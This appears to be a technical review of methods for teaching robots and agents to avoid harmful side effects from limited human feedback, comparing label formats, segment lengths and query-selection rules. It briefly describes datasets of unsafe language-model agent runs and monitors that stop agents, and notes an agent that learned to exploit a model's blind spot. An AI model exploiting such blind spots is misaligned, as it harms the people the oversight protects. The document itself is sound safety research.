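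A sensible interface would have the annotator mark only the point where the run becomes unacceptable. Violations are irreversible, so that mark fixes all 25 verdicts. The annotator is choosing among 26 possibilities, including "never", which carries at most 4.7 bits, compared with one bit for accepting or rejecting the whole run and 25 bits for 25 independent verdicts. The annotator would still have to keep track of how long the robot has been outside the boundaries, which is harder than noticing a fall.

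The counts also leave out the labelled runs from an existing dataset that the researchers used to train the network before the agent started learning. The 5,830 trajectories are only the ones they added later. When they repeated four tasks without this initial training, the average cost stayed below 25 on all four, but the rewards were lower. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the reward fell from 2,373 to 1,935.

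With a budget of 1,000 labelled trajectories, again in addition to the pretraining data, *TraCeS* kept the average cost below 25 on all twelve tasks, whereas the simpler method exceeded 25 on ten. The smaller budget mostly reduced the reward, which fell by a quarter in Walker2d, another simulated two-legged robot, but by only 4% in the easier Point Circle task. This budget still requires 25,000 verdicts on a Circle task and up to 50,000 on a 1,000-step task.

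Single verdicts on finished runs were less reliable. With 5,000 of them, the average cost stayed below 25 on only two of four tasks.

The researchers also flipped some of the verdicts at random. With 5% flipped, the average cost in Hopper, a task with a one-legged robot, rose from 18.0 to 33.9, while three other tasks stayed below 25. Human errors could be harder to handle. Random flips produce impossible sequences, such as a run that becomes unacceptable and then acceptable again, and the correct verdicts on either side can outweigh the wrong one. A person who misses the moment of damage may get every later verdict wrong and still produce a plausible sequence.

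### The test with a human annotator

The human study mentioned earlier used HalfCheetah. In each of three repetitions, every method learned from 100 verdicts on whether the robot fell over. The annotator then judged ten new runs per repetition without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Runs without a fall | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *TraCeS* | 20 of 30 | 66.7% |
| RLSF | 15 of 30 | 50.0% |
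| Separate estimates of cost and limit | 10 of 30 | 33.3% |

*TraCeS* and RLSF differ by five runs, which could easily be chance. The study also switched off the task reward, so staying upright was the robot's only goal. It therefore tests whether a method can learn from a person's verdicts, but not whether the robot can do a job while avoiding damage, which is harder because the task reward conflicts with avoiding damage.

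A household could realistically provide 100 verdicts, which take about 42 minutes at 25 seconds each. But a robot that still fails in a third of its runs is not ready to work near the owner's rugs, and *TraCeS* doesn't prevent violations while the agent is learning. The owner would want the robot to train in a simulator first.

### A small memory for damage over time

Srivastava and colleagues use a finite-state controller, a form of memory simple enough to plan with directly. The controller is a small set of nodes with rules for moving between them. At each step it receives a few yes/no facts, such as whether the car is in a puddle, whether pedestrians are near and whether the car is going fast. It then moves to another node or stays where it is. When the run ends, it classifies the run as no harm, mild harm or severe harm.

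For the rug with twenty squares, a controller could use seven nodes to count dirty squares from zero to "six or more", plus one node for the start of the run and one for the end. It doesn't have to record which squares are dirty, because the owner's verdict depends only on their number. But its input must include whether each square was clean beforehand, or it may count the same square twice.

The training data show each run's observations and its final category, but not which node the controller should have been in at each step. Srivastava (2023), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects*, describes how the learner fills this in:

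1. Start with random probabilities for moving between nodes.
2. For each labelled run, calculate how likely the controller is to be in each node at each step, given the observations and the owner's verdict.
3. Re-estimate the movement probabilities from these results.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the fit barely improves.

The second step assigns credit. It works forwards from the start of the run and backwards from the verdict, so the verdict affects the estimates for every earlier step of the run. The learner never has to divide the harm into a penalty for each step.

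The planner then treats the robot's situation and the controller's node as one combined state. With eight nodes, the 450 states of the box-pushing floor would become 3,600. The planner looks for the policy with the best task performance, subject to limits on the total slack and on how often each category of harm may occur. The robot can behave differently on the same square depending on how much damage it has done, which no state label can express.

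In the box-pushing task, a controller with eight nodes, trained on 75 labelled trajectories, classified 91.4% of 305 test trajectories correctly. A controller with four nodes classified only 67% correctly. At 25 seconds per verdict, 75 labels take about half an hour. But Srivastava trained each controller from ten random starts and kept the one that did best on the test trajectories. The method as tested therefore used 380 labels, which would take about 2.6 hours, and its accuracy on new trajectories is probably a little lower than 91.4%.

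Planning with this controller and a slack of 20 or 25% eliminated both mild and severe damage in 10,000 simulated runs. With 15%, the planner found no solution. This result is a weak test of the controller's memory, because the researchers allowed no damage of either kind. The robot therefore had to keep the rug clean, a rule that a penalty for each push could also express. The driving task is a better test, because the car may splash through some puddles as long as no pedestrians are near. There, a controller with seven nodes avoided all mild and severe harm with a slack of only 15%.

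The controller needs far fewer labels than *TraCeS*, partly because its designers provided the yes/no facts, so the learner only had to find out how puddles, pedestrians and speed combine over time. They also gave the planner an exact model of how the car moves. *TraCeS* needs neither the list of facts nor the model, because it takes the robot's full state as input and learns from runs the robot has made.

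## Choosing how finely to divide a trajectory

The owner can cut a run into segments and judge each one, a compromise between labelling every push and giving one verdict on the whole run. Shorter segments make it easier to find the harmful step, but the owner has to judge more of them.

### Yes/no verdicts and numerical totals

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, worked out how much the extra answers help. In their model, a run has $H$ steps in $m$ equal segments, and each step has an unknown reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. After each segment, the learner receives either a noisy numerical total of the segment's rewards or a yes/no verdict. A segment with a total reward of $x$ gets a "yes" with probability

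$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

which is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid. Regret here means the reward that the agent loses over all its runs because it doesn't follow the best policy from the start.

With yes/no verdicts, the bound on regret contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

and Du and colleagues proved that in the hardest problems no algorithm can avoid nearly the same exponential growth. The product $Hr_{\max}$ is the most that a run can earn. If it is 20, the factor is about 22,000 for one segment, 7.4 for five and 2.7 for ten.

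The sigmoid causes this because it is almost flat for large totals. Suppose the best policy earns 20 per run and a slightly worse one earns 18, with the difference spread evenly over the run.

| Segments per run | Chance of a "yes" per segment, best policy | Chance of a "yes" per segment, worse policy | Runs per extra "no" for the worse policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 99.99999% | Above 99.99999% | 76 million |
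| 5 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 23 |
| 10 | 88.1% | 85.8% | 4.4 |

With one verdict per run, the person approves nearly every run, so the learner can't tell the policies apart. Shorter segments have smaller totals, which fall on the steep part of the curve.

Very short segments are also a problem because their totals are close to zero, which makes "yes" and "no" about equally likely whatever the agent does. The lower bound on regret also contains a factor of $\sqrt{m}$, and the product of the two factors is smallest at about $m = Hr_{\max}$, or 20 segments in this example. The first few cuts therefore bring most of the benefit.

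Du and colleagues also simulated 100-step runs with a maximum reward of 0.5 per step, divided into between 1 and 100 segments. Regret fell rapidly as the number of segments grew. The exponential factor rises from 3.5 with 20 segments to 72 billion with one. Actual regret cannot grow that much because no run can lose more than 100 points, so the factor isn't an estimate of how much worse a single verdict will be.

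Dividing a trajectory into more segments hardly helps when the labels are numerical totals. Suppose each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total for 100 steps then has a standard deviation of 10. Ten subtotals of ten steps each have standard deviations of about 3.2, but their sum still has a standard deviation of 10. The learner compares policies by their total reward per run, so it gains little from the subtotals. The simulations showed the same result, although they used a tiny problem with three states.

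In this model the noise comes from the steps, but a person's errors may come from the act of rating instead. If each rating is independently off by about one point, regardless of the segment's length, the sum of ten ratings is off by about 3.2 points, compared with 1 for a single rating of the whole run. Dividing the run could then make the estimate of its total less accurate.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended both results to problems with too many states to learn about separately. They assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the number of features replaces the number of states and actions in the bounds. The exponential factor for yes/no verdicts stays the same. In their simulations, this factor was never above 3.3, yet regret fell substantially with more segments.

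Liu and colleagues also let the segments differ in length. Each segment adds a term to the bound that grows exponentially with the segment's length, so one long segment can make up most of the bound. Suppose a run has five segments that can each earn at most 4. If the owner lengthens one until it can earn 8 and shortens the others to 3, this part of the bound becomes about 3.3 times as large. Segments of equal length also did best in the simulations. They leave open whether a better algorithm could gain from dividing a run according to what happens in it.

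### Applying this to side effects

These papers study reward, and they count runs instead of the annotator's time. Their labels also depend on a segment's total reward, so they can differ from those given by a rule that rejects any segment with a harmful step. Suppose a robot earns 2 points on each of nine steps and loses 10 on the tenth by ruining a rug. The segment's total is 8, so the model predicts a "yes" 99.97% of the time, while an owner who follows the stricter rule would always reject it.

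Under the stricter rule, a verdict is most informative when the owner rejects half of the segments. If steps are harmful independently, this happens at about 7 steps per segment when 10% of steps are harmful, and about 69 when 1% are. The owner can therefore lengthen the segments as the robot improves.

Labeling time may grow more slowly than the number of verdicts, because the owner watches the run only once. Suppose watching 50 steps takes 23 seconds and each verdict takes 2 seconds. Including the viewing, one verdict per run then takes 25 seconds, five take 33 and ten take 43. Judging ten segments therefore takes 1.7 times as long as judging the whole run. Fifty verdicts would take about two minutes.

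Equal segments may also be awkward to judge. Du and colleagues argue that segments suit people because an annotator can concentrate on one behaviour, such as driving through an intersection or parking. But those behaviours vary in length, so equal cuts would often split them. An owner might reasonably prefer to cut a run at the points where the robot finishes one manoeuvre and starts another, even though equal lengths are better according to the theory.

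### Segment lengths in two systems

RLSF, the method that copies a segment's label to all its steps, can work with segments of any length. In their main tests, Chirra and colleagues used only the two extremes, single steps and whole trajectories. They chose single steps for tasks in which a robot has to avoid small obstacles, because the robot touches them only briefly.

The driving experiments also used single steps, but for a different reason. The untrained car was so unsafe that an evaluator would have rejected every long segment, leaving the learner with no accepted segments for comparison. Even if only 10% of steps were harmful, independently of each other, a harmless step in an eight-step segment would have a 52% chance of sharing the segment with a harmful one. RLSF penalizes any step that appears more often in rejected segments than in accepted ones, so with segments of eight steps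 or more it would penalize every step.

They used whole runs for the other seven tasks. Dividing these runs would have reduced the false penalties but required up to 1,000 labels per run.

*TraCeS* estimates how each step changes the chance that a run is still acceptable. It uses checkpoints instead of separate segments. A checkpoint verdict covers the whole run so far, so it accounts for harm that accumulates across segments. If an owner tolerates five dirty squares and the robot dirties two in each of three segments, every segment looks acceptable by itself, but the total at the third checkpoint is six, which exceeds the limit.

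The researchers tested three checkpoint intervals on simulated robots, using 1,000 labelled trajectories for each. Each trajectory has 1,000 steps, so the intervals correspond to 50, 25 and 10 verdicts per trajectory. The table shows the average cost, which should be at most 25, with the reward in brackets.

| Robot | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 16.3 (2,522) | 14.3 (2,767) | 14.0 (2,803) |
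| HalfCheetah | 21.3 (2,086) | 28.3 (2,131) | 22.6 (1,991) |
| Hopper | 18.0 (1,426) | 24.5 (1,505) | 26.3 (1,502) |
| Walker2d | 22.6 (1,657) | 29.6 (1,398) | 28.0 (1,380) |

Cutting the number of verdicts by 80% did no harm on Ant, but it pushed Hopper and Walker2d slightly over the limit. HalfCheetah exceeded the limit at 40 steps but not at 100, which suggests that some of the differences are due to chance. *TraCeS* plausibly explains the Walker2d result by noting that a fast walker operates close to the limit, so small errors about which steps were to blame noticeably change its behaviour.

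The earlier test with 5,000 single verdicts on finished runs included two of these robots. Ant stayed within the limit, with an average cost of 16.6 and a reward of 2,519. HalfCheetah's average cost rose to 50.8 and its reward fell to 1,530, though its cost varied widely between repetitions. Two other robots that had to run down an avenue had average costs of 26.6 and 6.2.

The sparse checkpoints did better than the final verdicts on both robots that appear in both tests, and they would also take less time to collect. Judging 1,000 runs at ten checkpoints each requires 10,000 verdicts and a million steps of watching, while judging 5,000 finished runs requires 5,000 verdicts and five million steps of watching. Giving a few more verdicts on a run is a good use of time for an annotator who is already watching it.

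In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) considers where to place a limited number of checkpoints in a long process, such as a production line. The hardest step to evaluate is the one furthest from its next checkpoint. If every step obscures earlier mistakes equally, spacing the checkpoints evenly minimizes this worst case. Otherwise, checkpoints should be closer together where the traces of a mistake fade fastest. For the box-pushing robot, this might mean checking the rug before the robot vacuums it.

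### Halving a rejected run

The owner doesn't have to fix the checkpoints in advance. If violations are irreversible, as *TraCeS* assumes, a run changes from acceptable to unacceptable only once. The owner can then search for that moment:

1. Judge the whole run. If it is acceptable, stop.
2. Judge the first 25 of its 50 steps. If they are already unacceptable, the first harmful step is among them. Otherwise it is among the last 25.
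3. Halve the remaining range in the same way until one step is left.

The range shrinks from 50 steps to 25, then to at most 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so the search takes at most six verdicts after the initial rejection. This is a form of group testing, like the pooled medical tests described earlier, where a laboratory splits a positive pool and tests the parts. If 1% of steps are harmful and the owner rejects 39.5% of runs, the owner gives at most 3.4 verdicts per run on average, compared with 50 labels if they label every step.

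Halving also works with existing checkpoints. If a run is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, the first violation lies in steps 21 to 40, and an annotator can find it with at most five more verdicts, all within that range.

The search finds only the first harmful step. To find the others, the owner has to judge the rest of the run separately after each discovery and search again. Finding three harmful steps can take 21 verdicts after the initial rejection, and finding seven can take 49, at which point the owner might as well label every step. Halving therefore works best for a robot that rarely does damage.

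Counting verdicts leaves out the time annotators spend watching. Suppose watching takes half a second per step, and judging a still picture of the room takes 2 seconds. The table excludes the time needed to press a button or find the right place in a video.

| How the owner finds the first harmful step | 50-step run | 1,000-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Watches from the start and stops at the first harm | 13 s on average | 250 s on average |
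| Halves the run, judging still pictures | At most 12 s | At most 20 s |
| Halves the run, watching only the new stretch each time | About 25 s | About 500 s |
| Halves the run, watching from the start each time | Up to 126 s | Up to 75 min |

Halving saves time only if the owner can judge a moment without watching what led up to it, as when a picture shows whether the rug is dirty. If the owner has to watch each new stretch, the stretches add up to about the length of the run, which is twice as much as watching until the damage appears. Restarting from the beginning each time takes far longer. Even with pictures, halving saves almost no time on a 50-step run, but it saves a lot on a 1,000-step run.

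Pictures don't work for harm that leaves no trace, such as splashing a pedestrian who then walks away. The search can also miss harm that is later reversed. Suppose the robot opens a door, closes it and opens it again. If the picture shows the door closed, the owner searches only the later half of the run and finds the second opening instead of the first.

Mistakes have a similar effect. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a search with six verdicts goes wrong 26% of the time. Taking the majority of three verdicts at each stage would reduce this to about 4%, but would triple the number of verdicts.

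### Step and outcome labels for language models

Researchers who train language models to reason face the same choice. They call labels for individual steps "process supervision" and labels for the final result "outcome supervision".

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared step labels with outcome labels on mathematics problems. A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem, and a larger model labelled them in place of humans. The researchers then trained other models on the labels and had each choose the best of 500 solutions. Models trained on step labels chose significantly better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data tested.

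The comparison held the number of solutions constant, so the process-supervised models received more labels. Part of their advantage also comes from solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer marks as correct. The advantage remained when the larger model supplied the outcome labels, which avoids most of this problem. Side effects pose the same problem, since a robot can deliver its box after ruining the rug.

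Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from step-by-step labels by at most a factor polynomial in the length of the run. The proof relies on standard assumptions about how well the data cover the relevant behaviour. They suggest that any larger gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But even a polynomial factor can require more data than a household can provide. If the factor were the square of the length, for example, learning from 50-step runs would take 2,500 times as much data.

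A system can estimate step labels without annotators if it can resume a solution from any step and check the results automatically. Each label measures how much the step raises or lowers the chance of success. Using this method for side effects requires an automatic check for damage. Without one, a person has to judge every resumed run.

Emadi describes a case in which the coverage assumption fails. In this model, the information a final outcome carries about an earlier step shrinks by a constant factor with each step in between. With 10,000 outcomes and one set of illustrative values, the learner can evaluate actions up to about 47 steps before the end if the factor is 0.85, and up to 72 if it is 0.90. At 0.85, doubling the outcomes extends this range by only about four steps.

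Whether this limit applies to side effects depends on the harm and on what the annotator sees. A broken vase is still broken at the end of the run, so the damage is visible in the final state. But if an agent forwards a private email and then deletes the sent copy, the mailbox may look normal at the end, and an annotator would need the log to know to reject the run.

Some recent datasets label the harmful actions of language-model agents by both run and step. *OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 204 runs of agents that operate a phone, half of them unsafe. Human annotators marked the first unsafe step in each unsafe run. Of the safe runs, 51 are corrected versions of unsafe ones. Pairing an unsafe run with its corrected version helps with credit assignment even without a step label, because the two differ mainly in the violation, but somebody has to produce the correction.

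Other projects add step labels to runs that already have an overall verdict. For *StepSafe* (2026), the language model GPT-5.6 Luna marked the first warning sign in each unsafe run, the point where the agent's behavior became unsafe, and the last action at which someone could still have prevented the harm. These marks determine whether, at each step up to the last mark, a monitor should let the agent continue, ask the user or stop the agent. For *DreamGuard* (2026), if the original data had no reliable step labels for a run, GPT-5.1 proposed which step was the first hazardous one. Two people then reviewed each proposal independently, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

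Both projects keep some runs with only an overall label, because the record doesn't support a precise boundary. More annotator effort therefore doesn't always produce finer labels. An annotator may be sure that an agent mishandled a customer's data over a long exchange and still be unable to name the message where it went wrong.

*ATBench* (2026), another collection of agent runs, has no step labels, but each unsafe run is labeled with its type of risk as well as an overall verdict. The risk labels help explain why a run was rejected, but they don't show where in the run the problem occurred.

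In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators each gave 216 runs of computer-use agents a single verdict of safe, unsafe or failed, for a total of 432 judgments. They agreed on 210 runs (97%), but they had a written safety criterion for each case, which an owner judging a household robot would usually lack. The number of judgments also doesn't show how long each log took to read. If reading takes most of the time, asking the annotators to mark the first unsafe action as well would add little work.

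## Choosing which states and trajectories to send to people

The robot must choose which states or runs the owner judges, whichever kind of label the owner prefers. Picking them at random is simple, but it wastes most of the owner's time when side effects are rare. If 1% of actions are harmful, collecting 20 harmful examples takes about 2,000 state labels, or 67 minutes at 2 seconds each. With a rule that raised the share of harmful actions among the queries to 10%, the robot would need about 200 labels, or less than 7 minutes of the owner's time.

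Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, when they trained an agent to eat apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Only about ten of 500 clips of random behaviour showed the agent eating an apple. A contractor spent eight hours on all 500, or about 48 minutes for each clip of the agent eating an apple. Eating an apple is the agent's goal, but the same calculation would apply to a side effect such as breaking a vase.

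One remedy is to use more detailed labels. The contractor drew a curve over each clip to score every moment, with the score rising as the agent approached an apple and becoming negative near an edge. Almost any clip is informative with such labels, and the agent ate two of the three apples on average. With only three labels (good, unsafe and neutral), it ate barely one. But curves help only if danger builds up gradually. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, a situation that goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly.

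The other remedy is to choose better clips or states. The rules below all do this using what the robot has learned so far. This makes them efficient but also gives them a shared weakness.

### Critical states

A critical state is a state chosen for a query because an answer there should correct the learned penalty most. The journal version of the adaptive querying method by Anand and Saisubramanian picks such states in rounds:

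1. Group the states into clusters with similar features. The simulated experiments used three clusters.
2. Compare the labels from the last round with what the model predicted before it received them.
3. Average the errors within each cluster, and divide the next round's queries in proportion to these averages.
4. Give every cluster at least one query, and pick the states within each cluster at random.

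The second step uses the old predictions because a model already trained on an answer may reproduce it, which would hide the earlier mistake.

To measure the error in a state, the method counts what share of the actions falls into each category of harm (none, mild or severe). If $\hat{p}$ stands for the shares in the answers and $\hat{q}$ for the shares in the predictions, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

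$$D = \sum_{l} \hat{p}(l) \ln \frac{\hat{p}(l)}{\hat{q}(l)}$$

where $l$ runs over the three categories. The paper calls the cluster's average divergence its "information gain", although it measures how wrong past predictions were and not how much an answer should reduce uncertainty.

In the paper's example, the model predicted that all four actions in a state were harmless, so $\hat{q} = (1, 0, 0)$. The label for one action then came back as severe, so $\hat{p} = (0.75, 0, 0.25)$. The formula as printed now divides 0.25 by zero. An implementation has to avoid this somehow, for instance by adding 0.01 to every category and rescaling the shares so that they sum to 1. The divergence is then about 0.61 nats, or 0.88 bits. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

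The same correction gives the following values for other mistakes.

| Prediction for the four actions | Labels received | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| All harmless | First action severe | 0.61 |
| All harmless | First action mild | 0.61 |
| First action severe | First action mild | 0.79 |
| First action severe | All harmless | 0.25 |
| Third action severe | First action severe | 0 |

The measure sensibly counts a missed harm for more than a false alarm, but it treats a missed mild harm like a missed severe one and penalizes confusing the two more than missing the harm altogether. The last row is the most worrying. The model is wrong about which action is harmful, so the robot may ruin the rug while avoiding a harmless move, yet the measured error is zero because the shares match. The 2024 version by Anand and Saisubramanian compares the labels action by action, which would catch this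 mistake, but it puts severity labels into a formula meant for probabilities. The values also depend on the size of the correction. Adding 0.001 instead of 0.01 raises the first value from 0.61 to 1.17.

Suppose three clusters have average errors of 0.61, 0.10 and 0, and the robot may ask about 20 states. Their shares are 86%, 14% and 0%, so the first two clusters get 17 and 2 queries after rounding down. The third gets one query in case the model has missed something.

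Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method on three simulated tasks: driving without damaging grass, reaching a goal without breaking vases, and pushing a box past hazard zones. Simulated people gave the answers. Choosing critical states led to penalties similar to or lower than those from choosing states at random. Random selection probably works fairly well on these tasks because the model's features combine in only four ways in the first two tasks and eight in the third. Random queries should soon cover every combination unless one is rare.

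The difference was larger in a study where 30 people trained a real robot arm to carry a toy and a box past fragile objects. The arm's average penalty was 3.83 after training with critical states and 11.55 with random ones (a mild collision has a penalty of 5 and a severe one 10). People rated the workload about the same in both cases (2.34 and 2.26 out of 7). However, they rated the robot only 3.14 out of 7 for asking about the states they considered important, so its questions may seem odd to an owner even when they are useful.

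### Novel runs

RLSF, which copies a segment's verdict to each of its steps, has a simpler rule for choosing runs. Chirra and colleagues record the states in every run the evaluator has judged. After each round of practice, they send the evaluator every run with at least a set number of unrecorded states. As the robot settles into a routine, fewer runs qualify, so the number of queries declines without a planned schedule.

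Exact matches are rare when a state consists of continuous measurements, so the method converts each state into a short code. It multiplies the state's list of numbers by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. Similar states usually get the same code. With two signs there are only four codes, and the robot would run out of new ones almost immediately. With fifty there are more than $10^{15}$, so nearly every state might count as new. Doubling every number in a state leaves its code unchanged, which could make harms that depend on size, such as speeding, harder to notice. (The paper's pseudocode looks for states that are already in the record, which appears to be a misprint.)

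Chirra and colleagues compared this rule, novelty sampling, with random sampling and with entropy sampling, which picks the runs whose steps have the most uncertain predictions on average. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 queries, and the other methods were allowed 2,000. Novelty sampling produced the best results, followed by entropy sampling and then random sampling. They ran the experiment only three times, and a script supplied the verdicts. In a second comparison, in which a cart balances a pole, novelty sampling used 3,600 queries and the other methods were allowed 4,000.

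So novelty sampling reduced the number of queries only slightly, but the agent learned more from the queries it made. Labeling would still take far more time than a household could spare, since 1,950 verdicts at 25 seconds each would take 13.5 hours.

Entropy sampling can overlook brief harms because it averages uncertainty over the whole run. Suppose the model predicts a 50% chance of harm at one step of a 500-step run and no chance at the others. The run's average entropy is 1/500, or 0.002 bits. A run with a predicted 1% chance of harm at every step averages 0.081 bits, so it goes to the evaluator first. Ranking runs by their most uncertain step would avoid this, but a single odd prediction could push a run to the top.

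Novelty sampling doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and the model was less accurate on novel runs. But it measures novelty using only states, because including actions made the results worse. If a robot has often stood next to a vase and now swings its arm there for the first time, the run counts as novel only if the swing leads to enough unfamiliar states.

The owner also can't tell in advance how many queries to expect. Among the tasks with verdicts on whole runs, the average number of queries ranged from 647 for a simulated swimmer to 4,170 for Walker2d. *TraCeS* reports that RLSF used 15,227 labelled trajectories on the paper's own version of Walker2d, with no straightforward way to cap the number. An owner with two hours would need to add a limit and a way of ranking the novel runs.

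### Runs with uncertain costs

*TraCeS* selects runs by how widely their predicted costs are spread. For each step, its network outputs a probability distribution over possible costs instead of a single number. The score of a run with $T$ steps is the coefficient of variation of its total cost, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{Var}[c_t]}}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[c_t]}$$

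Here $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$. The method sends the runs with the highest scores to the annotator.

Dividing by the mean can rank runs strangely. Suppose one run has an expected cost of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and another has an expected cost of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. In *TraCeS*, a run with cost $c$ has a probability of $e^{-c}$ of being acceptable. The first run is therefore about 98% likely to be acceptable, or 94% if its cost is one standard deviation higher. For the second run, the probability ranges from 22% to 61% within one standard deviation of the expected cost. A verdict on the second run would resolve more doubt, but the first has the higher score (2 compared with 0.5). This may sometimes be useful, because it makes the owner check runs that the model predicts are safe.

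A run's score also depends on its length. If all steps have the same mean and standard deviation, the score of a run of $T$ steps is the score of one step divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so a 400-step run scores a twentieth as much as a single step.

A more fundamental problem is that the spread comes from a single network. Suppose the owner rejected every run that crossed the rug beside the window. One network might learn to penalize crossing the rug and another to penalize being near the window, and both would fit the labels. Each network's predictions could have little spread, so the spread would not reveal this ambiguity. Training several networks and comparing their predictions can reveal such disagreements, but this takes more computation. *TraCeS* describes its score as a lightweight proxy, not as this kind of estimate.

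The researchers compared this rule with random selection on twelve simulated tasks, using 1,000 labelled trajectories for each and averaging over eight repetitions. With random selection, the average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on Hopper (31.1, compared with 18.0 with the rule) and on BallRun, in which a ball runs down an avenue (30.8, compared with 24.3). Both methods stayed within the limit on the other ten tasks, and selecting by spread earned a higher reward on eight of them. The differences in cost were less consistent, with random selection averaging a lower cost on five of the twelve tasks.

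Selecting by spread therefore seems to help most on the difficult tasks. Random selection did better here than you might expect from the earlier argument about rare harms, probably because runs from an agent that is still learning contain many violations.

### Behaviour that hasn't happened yet

All the runs in the last two methods come from an agent that has already acted, so the damage is done before anyone judges it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this with a method called ReQueST, which asks about imagined behaviour:

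1. Train a simulator on recorded behaviour, so that it can predict how the world responds to actions.
2. Search the simulator for runs that would be informative to label.
3. Have a person label each step of these runs as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several reward models on the labels, and repeat from the second step.

The search looks for four kinds of run. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) illustrates each with a car-racing game in which the car should stay on the road.

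| What the search maximizes | Purpose | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between the reward models | Resolve uncertainty | Drove to the edge of the road and slowed down |
| Predicted reward | Find bad behaviour that the models consider good | Drove along the road and took a turn |
| Predicted penalty | Add examples of unsafe behaviour | Left the road as quickly as possible |
| Difference from earlier queries | Cover more kinds of behaviour | Stood still |

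Reddy and colleagues include the last kind because the models' disagreement is unreliable early in training. The stationary car shows that an unfamiliar run may not be informative, but these examples come from a model that had already finished training.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started in one corner of the map during training and in the opposite corner, near the trap, during the final test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other methods, which collected labels only for runs from the training corner, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The comparison favours ReQueST because agents that start in the training corner rarely get near the trap. Although ReQueST's agent avoided the trap, it reached the goal in only roughly 60 to 80% of tests, according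 to a chart by Leike and Reddy.

In another experiment, Reddy and colleagues tested the search's contribution more directly by letting a competing method draw random examples from the same simulator. ReQueST still learned with fewer labels in the navigation task and in a test with handwritten digits, and it earned clearly more reward in the racing game. Simulated users answered all the queries, and they ran each experiment three times.

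Rahtz and colleagues then used real people for their 3D test. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. One contractor spent eight hours labelling the 500 random clips and another two hours labelling 200 clips that the system had optimized for the highest or lowest predicted reward. The paper reports about 90 seconds per clip, but the totals work out at 51. Performance levelled off after about 250 clips, or three and a half hours of labelling. These clips included both random and optimized ones, so the result doesn't show how much the optimization helped.

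ReQueST reduced falls during training by a factor of 3 to 20 compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which needed more than 900 falls to learn to avoid the edge. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring.

Exploration took 94% of the human time, so choosing good questions saves little. The owner of the box-pushing robot would have to spend 160 hours, or 20 eight-hour days, steering it around the house without damaging anything. The simulator could be reused for other tasks in the same house, but a real home might need even more data than the arena did.

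### Harms that the model doesn't recognise

Suppose some boxes have a metal edge that scratches the oak floor, and the robot's features don't include the edge. One in 200 pushes on the oak involves such a box, but the owner has so far judged only pushes with ordinary boxes. The model now predicts a 0.1% chance of harm for every push on the oak.

| Selection rule | What happens to pushes with a metal-edged box |
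|---|---|
| Critical states | The cluster with the oak floor has shown no errors, so it gets one query per round. Finding a scratch takes 200 rounds on average. |
| Entropy | Each push has an entropy of 0.011 bits and ends up near the bottom of the list. |
| Novelty | The record already contains these states, so the runs don't count as new. |
| Spread of costs | The labels give the network no reason to predict a different spread for these pushes. |
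| Disagreement between models | All the models have learned from the same approvals, so they agree. |
| Highest predicted reward | The search may well produce a push across the oak, but the owner sees a scratch only if the simulator can draw one. |

Searching for the highest predicted reward has the best chance, in principle, of revealing the harm, because it shows the owner what the robot would try to do. But the simulator must have learned about metal edges and scratches, and a designer who overlooked the harm may also have left it out of the recordings.

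Clusters can hide a harm even when the robot has the right feature. If the robot records which boxes have metal edges but the clusters depend only on the surface, pushes of metal-edged boxes still share a cluster with thousands of harmless pushes. A designer could make a separate cluster for them, but only after somebody has thought of metal edges.

Training can also make a blind spot matter more, as when the Road Runner agent in Saunders and colleagues' study learned to exploit one. A robot that looks for the route with the lowest penalty will similarly prefer floors where the model wrongly predicts no damage, so an error that affects few runs at first may affect many after the robot replans.

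### Random audits

One reply is to reserve some labels for states or runs chosen at random, whatever the model predicts. If a fraction $p$ of the robot's actions is harmful, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss the harm is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of actions are harmful, the chance of finding none in 300 checks is about 5%. An owner who finds no harmful actions in 300 checks can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%. At 2 seconds per check, this takes ten minutes. Reaching the same confidence for a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks, or 100 minutes of the owner's two hours.

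Judging whole runs lets the owner check more steps in the same time. In ten minutes, the owner can judge 300 single steps or, at 25 seconds per run, 24 runs of 50 steps each, for a total of 1,200 steps. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of including at least one harmful step is 26% with single steps and 70% with whole runs. The advantage shrinks if harmful steps cluster in a few runs or if the owner overlooks damage more often in a long run than in a single step.

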